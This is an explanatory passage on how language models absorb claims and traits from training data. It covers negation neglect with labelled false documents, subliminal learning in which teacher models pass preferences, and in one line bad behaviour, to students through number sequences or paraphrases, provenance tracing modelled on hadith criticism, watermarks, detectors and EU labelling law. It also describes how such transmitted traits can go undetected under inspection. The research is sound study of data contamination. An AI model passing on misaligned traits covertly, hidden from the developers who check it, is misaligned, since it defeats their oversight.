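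Tian and Rizoiu also trained models on Facebook posts that exaggerated the number of people arrested for arson in the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Some models dropped the exaggerated number but still said that police had arrested people for arson. When the researchers put a figure of 24 in the training text but kept the misleading wording about arrests, the models still repeated the claim, which a fact-checker who looked only at the number would have missed.

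### Documents that say they are false

Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, tested how well warnings on false documents work during training. In one set of about 10,000 documents, the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. Each document began and ended with a statement that the story was entirely untrue.

Across four sets of invented claims, models trained on documents with these warnings treated the claims as false about 9% of the time on average, compared with about 15% for models trained without the warnings. The warnings therefore had no visible benefit. Earlier in 2026, Mayne and colleagues had named this effect negation neglect. According to Penman, they also found that a model trained on examples of bad behaviour labelled as forbidden adopted the behaviour almost as often as one trained on the same examples without labels.

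The same models handle such a warning correctly when it appears in a prompt. Penman suggests that training may differ because the warning makes up so few of the tokens. Each token in the story changes the weights to make the story more probable, and only a few tokens at either end have the opposite effect.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) found a similar contrast. When an unmodified model was given a false fact in its prompt and then challenged, it stuck to the fact in only 0.6% of conversations. Training a model on documents that asserted a false fact had a deeper effect. The study used a tool to measure signs of falsity in the trained model's internal activity, and the reading was 0.006 for that fact, compared with 0.324 for false facts that other models had learned.

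Negation neglect is a more serious problem for default trust than ordinary gullibility. A statement that a report is untrue is about as clear a defeater as there could be, yet in negation neglect it has no effect, even though it is attached to the report. At least one of the bixonimania preprints carried such a statement, and a model trained on many copies of that preprint might well have come to treat the disease as real anyway.

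*Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025) still supports using labels. It proposes that 5% to 10% of the text in a model's later training be false claims that fact-checkers have labeled as such. Each would come with a correction, which Sheeran's documents didn't have. The correction could matter because it gives the model a true sentence to learn.

Penman's own solution is a small additional network, called Goggles, that doesn't rely on the text. It adjusts the changes to the weights while the model trains on documents the developer has identified as fictional. Models trained this way on the documents without warnings treated the claims as false about 91% of the time. But the method doesn't help a model recognise a bad source, since someone must first decide which documents to put through it. Penman tested it only on a model with 8 billion weights.

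### Owls and number sequences

In the experiments so far, the documents at least stated what the model learned. In subliminal learning, the data doesn't even mention it. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 with the following procedure:

1. They gave a model, the teacher, an instruction saying that it loved owls.
2. They had it continue sequences of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982".
3. They discarded every answer that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers.
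4. They trained a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the instruction about owls.
5. They asked the student to name its favourite animal.

Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) report in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* that the student model chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the original model did. Teacher models trained to behave badly also passed that behaviour on through numbers.

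In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, this worked when the teacher and student came from the same base model or from models that behaved very similarly. They also proved a result that helps to explain why. In a simplified version, suppose that extra training has changed the teacher's weights by a small amount d. Its outputs then change by about Jd, where J records how much each output depends on each weight. A student that starts from the same weights and takes a small step towards the teacher's outputs changes its own weights in the direction JᵀJd. The two changes agree in direction if their product is positive, and that product is

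d · JᵀJd = |Jd|²

which can't be negative. Copying the teacher on any subject therefore tends to pull the student towards the teacher's weights in general, including whatever part of d makes it favour owls. A student that starts from different weights has a different J, so the argument no longer applies.

No account of testimony covers this case. The numbers contain no claim about owls for a reductionist to check or an anti-reductionist to accept by default. Nobody gave an assurance, and Lackey's view that we learn from what speakers state doesn't help, because the teacher stated only numbers. Defeaters don't apply either, since a preference for owls is neither true nor false. The student is more like a child who picks up her father's accent while he reads out telephone numbers.

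*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) makes the comparison with testimony look even weaker. It trained students on numbers alone and examined how they represented images. In 53 of 56 students, the representations of unrelated images moved closer to the teacher's trait, and the shift was similar whether the teacher loved the trait or hated it. A hearer who couldn't tell whether a speaker was praising or condemning something would learn very little from the testimony. But the students' words did depend on the teacher's attitude. Students of owl-loving teachers named the owl as their favourite 9% of the time, and students of owl-hating teachers never did.

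Gisler and colleagues found that a preference can pass from one model to another even through sentences that say the opposite. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love dolphins and had it paraphrase insults such as "Dolphins are vicious bullies who terrorize other sea-creatures." Another model discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning. A student model trained on the rest chose dolphins 18 points more often than one trained on paraphrases by a model with no such instruction. The difference was 19 points when the sentences had nothing to do with animals. The effect was strong for only two of the five animals they tried, and it was not significant for owls. Developers train on trillions of tokens of paraphrased web text, and a filter that checks paraphrases for accuracy would let ones like these through.

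### How robust the effect is

The effect can be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied it in openly available models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA trains a small add-on and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. The effect depended on the size of the add-on and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. In one case, a student named wolves in 50% of its answers under the system prompt from its training and in 13% with no system prompt, compared with 9% for the original model.

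Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, disagree that the effect is an artifact of LoRA. They produced it in a small model while training all its weights, so "artifact" seems too strong as a general description. They also found that the teacher and student don't have to share a base model, though the effect is much stronger when they do. When the two were the same model, 97% of students favoured the teacher's animal more than any untreated student did, typically by 35 percentage points. When they had different starting weights and had seen their training text in a different order, only 19% did, typically by less than one point.

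A student model picks up a teacher's preference more easily when it learns from the teacher's probabilities for each token, as in some forms of distillation. A liking for bears passed between different models this way in 26 of 30 pairings, partly because the teacher gave words for animals higher probabilities and the student could learn from those directly. When Tang and colleagues removed the animals' names from the calculation, much less of the preference passed to the student.

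In a chain of models, the trait fades slowly. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to prefer owls and passed the numbers it generated down ten generations. Each generation was a fresh copy of the same model, trained only on the previous one's numbers. When asked about choosing an animal, the original model never mentioned owls and the teacher always did. The first student mentioned them in 55.6% of answers and the tenth in 21.1%, averaged over three chains. The researchers had picked two of the three teachers because most of their output passed the numbers-only filter, so a typical chain might pass on less of the trait.

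When Vo and colleagues removed the usual system prompt, the tenth-generation students stopped mentioning owls, but measurements of their internal activity still showed a shift in the teacher's direction. A developer who tested one of these students without that prompt would have found nothing unusual, and would have seen only numbers in its training data. Gisler and colleagues suggest keeping track of which model generated the data and testing that model instead.

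## Can the origin of a claim be traced again?

Developers can keep track of which model wrote their training data only if the data comes with provenance, a record of where a text came from and what it relied on. Hearers need provenance too, whichever view of testimony they hold. A reductionist who knew that "4 a.m." came from a woman beside the river could ask whether she was a good witness. An anti-reductionist may believe the time by default, but would still need to know about the woman and the newspaper to look for the stopped clock or the printed correction.

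### Grading a report by the people who passed it on

Muslim scholars built a discipline on tracing where hadith, reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said and did, came from. As false hadith multiplied in the late seventh century, scholars began to demand an isnad, a list of the people who had passed the report on. The jurist al-Shafi'i, quoted in a history of hadith criticism from the Yaqeen Institute, an Islamic research organisation, compared people who don't ask for an isnad to someone gathering wood at night, who may carry home a viper in the bundle.

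By the mid-eighth century, critics were checking these chains link by link. They first had to know who each transmitter was. By the ninth century, critics treated a transmitter as unknown, and the report as unreliable, unless two well-known transmitters had identified and quoted that person.

Critics then judged accuracy by comparing a transmitter's reports with those of other students of the same teachers. They gave less weight to character. Ismail ibn Ulayyah once got so drunk that he had to ride home on a donkey, but critics still accepted his hadith because he transmitted them reliably. However, they excluded known forgers, no matter how good their memories were.

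Critics also checked that each teacher and student in the chain could have met, by comparing the teacher's date of death with the student's age and finding out where each had lived. They watched for transmitters who left out their immediate source. For example, a student who slipped out of a class might get the missed hadith from a classmate but quote only the teacher.

A chain receives the grade of its weakest transmitter. That grade is best understood as an upper limit, because small risks add up over a long chain.

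Corroboration could raise a report's grade. Critics distinguished between a second student who had heard the same teacher, which supports the claim that the teacher said it, and a separate report from another companion of Muhammad, which supports the claim that Muhammad said it. Two chatbots that learned from the tourism page are like the two students. Their agreement is evidence of what the page contained, whereas the river gauge would be evidence of when the wall fell. Scholars reserved the highest grade for reports with so many transmitters at every stage that they could not have conspired or all made the same mistake. Early proposals for the number required ranged from two to seventy, but most scholars eventually rejected a fixed number. (Separate chains count for more because their errors are less likely to coincide.)

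A forger could still attach a respected chain to an invented report. Modern historians think this happened more often than traditional critics believed. Joseph Schacht argued in 1950 that chains "grew backwards" because later scholars expected a complete list of names and filled in the missing ones. Demanding sources gives people a reason to make them up, and language models also invent references when users ask for them.

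### What training removes

A model's weights contain no record of sources, so a hadith critic couldn't use them to find out who made a claim, the order in which sources passed it on, or whether a source saw the event or only heard about it. The weights also don't keep chains separate, since ten copies of one page and ten independent reports can both make the same sentence more probable. A model can name a source when asked, but it generates that name the same way it generates the rest of its answer.

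*Grading the Narrators* (Raja, 2026) applies hadith grading to systems in which several AI programs extract, rewrite and combine claims. Each claim comes with a list of every source and program that handled it, and each source or program has a grade that rises or falls as people check its work. The system then accepts the claim, sends it for review or sets it aside.

In a test on 20,000 claims from physics textbooks, the system set aside every claim that had passed through a rejected source, which mainly shows that the software followed its rule. In a harder test, it had to work out the sources' grades from checked examples. It got three of four right but missed the source with the most errors, because too few of the checked claims came from that source. With the content checker Raja used, the system could cover at most 4.8% of the claims. The method is promising for systems that keep records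 from the start, but it can't recover a chain already lost in a model's training.

### Marks in the choice of words

A watermark is a pattern in a text's wording that someone with the right key can detect. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, a method from Google DeepMind. When several words would do equally well, such as "overcast" and "grey", a model normally chooses between them with a random number. With a watermark, the choice depends on a secret key and the preceding few words.

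A simplified watermark shows how detection works. The model draws two candidate words using its normal probabilities. The key gives each word a score of 0 or 1 that looks random, and the model keeps the word with the higher score. If the candidates are different words, the kept word scores 1 three quarters of the time, because it scores 0 only when both candidates do. In ordinary text, words score 1 half the time. Over 200 such choices, watermarked text should contain about 150 ones and ordinary text about 100, give or take 7. Over ten choices, watermarked text should contain seven or eight ones, but ordinary text has a 17% chance of containing at least seven.

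Short passages and factual ones are hard to test for a watermark. In Anthropic's example, only "Mathematica" can correctly complete the title of Isaac Newton's *Principia*, so the model has no choice of words in which to leave a mark. If a watermarking model had written the tourism page, the mark would be in the description of the town, but probably not in the time of the flood.

A complete rewrite removes a watermark, so the mark on the tourism page would be lost if the second model retold the story in its own words. Developers also use different keys, and Anthropic's key can't identify text from another company's model. The student couldn't run the test either, because detection is in private preview for organisations such as regulators, fact-checkers and news media, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*.

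A mark also doesn't show that the model originated the text. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press releases written by people could carry an AI mark even if Claude had only cleaned up or translated them. The warning is right about translation, because Claude chooses every word, but light proofreading usually changes too few words for anyone to detect the mark.

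Watermarks can sometimes reveal that one model learned from another. *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (2025) explains that researchers call watermarked data radioactive if a statistical test on a model can show that the model was trained on it. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) found that a student model can pick up a mark even when it learns only from another model's scores and not from its text. The mark was still detectable after further training, though deliberate attempts to remove it weakened it. Such tests could help settle accusations of distillation, but they wouldn't show which claims had passed from one model to the other.

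### Filtering training text with a detector

Detectors work without a key. They learn from examples to estimate how likely it is that a model wrote a text, based only on its style. In *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025) tested whether a detector could protect later models when nobody had labelled the training data.

They trained two small models, with 117 million and 360 million weights, over nine generations on mixtures of Wikipedia text and text from earlier generations. Before each round, they used a detector to decide how often to sample each text. If q is the detector's estimate that a model wrote a text, that text's weight was proportional to

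(1 − q)ᵇ

where b is at least 1, and larger values favour human-looking text more strongly. With b = 2, for example, a text that the detector rates 50% likely to be model-written is 25 times as likely to be drawn as one it rates 90% likely.

Models trained on all the text got worse over the generations, while those trained on the weighted samples did not. When half of the available text was human, the weighted samples even worked slightly better than human text alone, so some of the model-generated text must have been useful. Using the detector lowered final perplexity by a modest 1.5% to 7.4% in eleven of twelve comparisons, and by 25.7% in the other. The experiment also only adjusted models already trained on a large collection, so it doesn't show how well the method would work when training a large model from scratch.

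The detector was 94.8% accurate on familiar kinds of text and 86.1% accurate on unfamiliar subjects and a model it hadn't seen. Suppose a developer uses a detector with the lower accuracy to remove AI text from a collection in which a third of the pages are model-written. If it is equally accurate on both kinds of page, the AI share falls to about 7%, but the developer also discards 14% of the human pages. This hardly matters for a well-known event, but one of the discarded pages could be the only newspaper report of the flood.

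### Text from before chatbots

Developers can avoid most model-generated text by using text collected before late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. They have to rely on the archive's capture date, because anyone can put a false date on a page. If Common Crawl captured the newspaper's article in 2019, no later chatbot can have written that copy. The student can also compare the copy with the tourism page, and might find that the woman had said "a little after four".

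Old text has errors too. By 2017, the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" had appeared in published papers, and the phantom reference from Elsevier's template had spread. Collections of old text also become less useful as the world changes, since they can't include a corrected drug dose or a flood that happened last year.

Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, suggest that libraries, universities and cultural organisations maintain "knowledge sanctuaries", protected collections of scientific, historical and cultural knowledge that people have checked. Unlike an old web snapshot, they could take in new material. But checking takes time, so the curators would probably get to the history of one town's flood wall late, if at all.

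### Estimating which documents shaped an answer

A developer who still has the training collection can try to work backwards from an answer. The direct method would be to remove the tourism page, train the model again and see whether "4 a.m." became less probable. Repeating this for every page would be far too expensive, so researchers use influence functions to estimate the result without retraining. If a collection has n documents, removing document z changes the model's loss on answer a (a measure of how improbable the model finds it) by about

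(1/n) ∇L(a) · H⁻¹∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) describes how the loss on the document changes with each weight, and ∇L(a) does the same for the answer. H describes how the training loss curves as the weights change together. The result is large and positive when learning the document makes the answer more probable.

For a model with 400 billion weights, the matrix H would have 1.6 × 10²³ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. Marchal and colleagues see promise in influence functions but warn that such methods may not scale to the largest models.

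Copies also make the origin harder to trace. If five websites have copied the tourism page, removing any one would barely change the answer, so each may look unimportant even though together they explain it. A page about a different flood might score highly because its wording is similar. Even if the method did pick out the tourism page, the developer would still have to find out where its owner got the time.

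### Why a working link is not a traced chain

A chatbot that searches the web can avoid losing track of sources by linking to the pages it uses, but a linked page may not support the claim. Researchers therefore measure both what share of links support the claims next to them and what share of claims have adequate support. Suppose an answer makes four claims and gives links for three of them, and two of the linked pages support what the chatbot wrote. Two thirds of the links support their claims, but only half of the claims have support. Readers need both figures because a system could improve the first by giving fewer links.

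A link can also mislead readers about where an answer came from. A system may generate "4 a.m." from its weights and then find a page that gives the same time. The page is still useful for checking the answer, but it isn't the answer's source.

Even a page that supports the claim may only repeat an earlier source, and another model may have written it. Raja points out that a claim may go through a scraper, then a program that compiles articles, then another that writes the answer, and any of them can change it. A list of the pages consulted doesn't show where a change happened. The student could trace the flood claim only if the tourism page linked to the newspaper and the newspaper named the woman.

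Marchal and colleagues propose that AI agents keep signed records of who asked for what, which sources they used and how they combined them. A cryptographic signature can show who made a record and whether anyone has altered it since, but a forger could still sign a false record. Detailed records also create a privacy risk, because someone could use them for surveillance. If the woman had spoken to the reporter anonymously, a complete public record would expose her.

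### What European law requires

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark the systems' output in a machine-readable form. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), this duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that entered the market on or after that date, and since 2 December 2026 to older ones. According to another law firm, Paul Weiss, a further requirement that different watermark detectors work together takes effect on 2 February 2027.

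Breaking the transparency rules can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The business federation FEDIL notes that companies don't have to label content they published before the duty applied. Much of the model-written text already on the web will therefore stay unmarked.

Publishers have a separate duty to tell readers when text on matters of public interest is AI-generated. The European Commission explains that this duty applies only if nobody has reviewed the text or taken editorial control of it. The owner of the tourism site could probably publish the page without a label after reading it, even without checking the time. The Commission's guidelines also exempt routine spelling and grammar corrections, according to the CADE Project's *European Commission publishes guidance on AI Act transparency requirements*.

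The Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. This duty is in Chapter V, which has applied since 2 August 2025, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. A summary can show that a model learned from Common Crawl or from synthetic data, which would help someone judge whether two models are likely to share errors, but it doesn't link any particular answer to a document.

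European law therefore helps people find out whether AI produced a text and roughly what a model was trained on, but none of the provisions described here would let the student trace the claim back to the woman by the river.

### A known origin can still be wrong

Knowing where a claim came from doesn't settle whether it is true. Marchal and colleagues make this point about labels on AI-generated content, since such content can be trustworthy and unlabeled content can mislead. The point also applies when a claim's whole chain is known. Tracing bixonimania to its source leads to the researchers who invented it, whereas a proof that passes Lean's checks is correct whether or not anyone knows which model wrote it.

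The historian Jonathan Brown found examples from the ninth and tenth centuries of hadith critics rejecting reports because of their content. He argues that they deliberately gave the impression of judging only the chains of transmission, to protect themselves against rationalist opponents.

In the flood example, suppose every link kept a perfect record and the student could trace the claim from the second model back through the tourism page, the first model and the newspaper to the woman. The student would then know that the woman said the wall fell a little after four. But the woman would still be wrong if she had read the time from a clock that stopped when the power failed.
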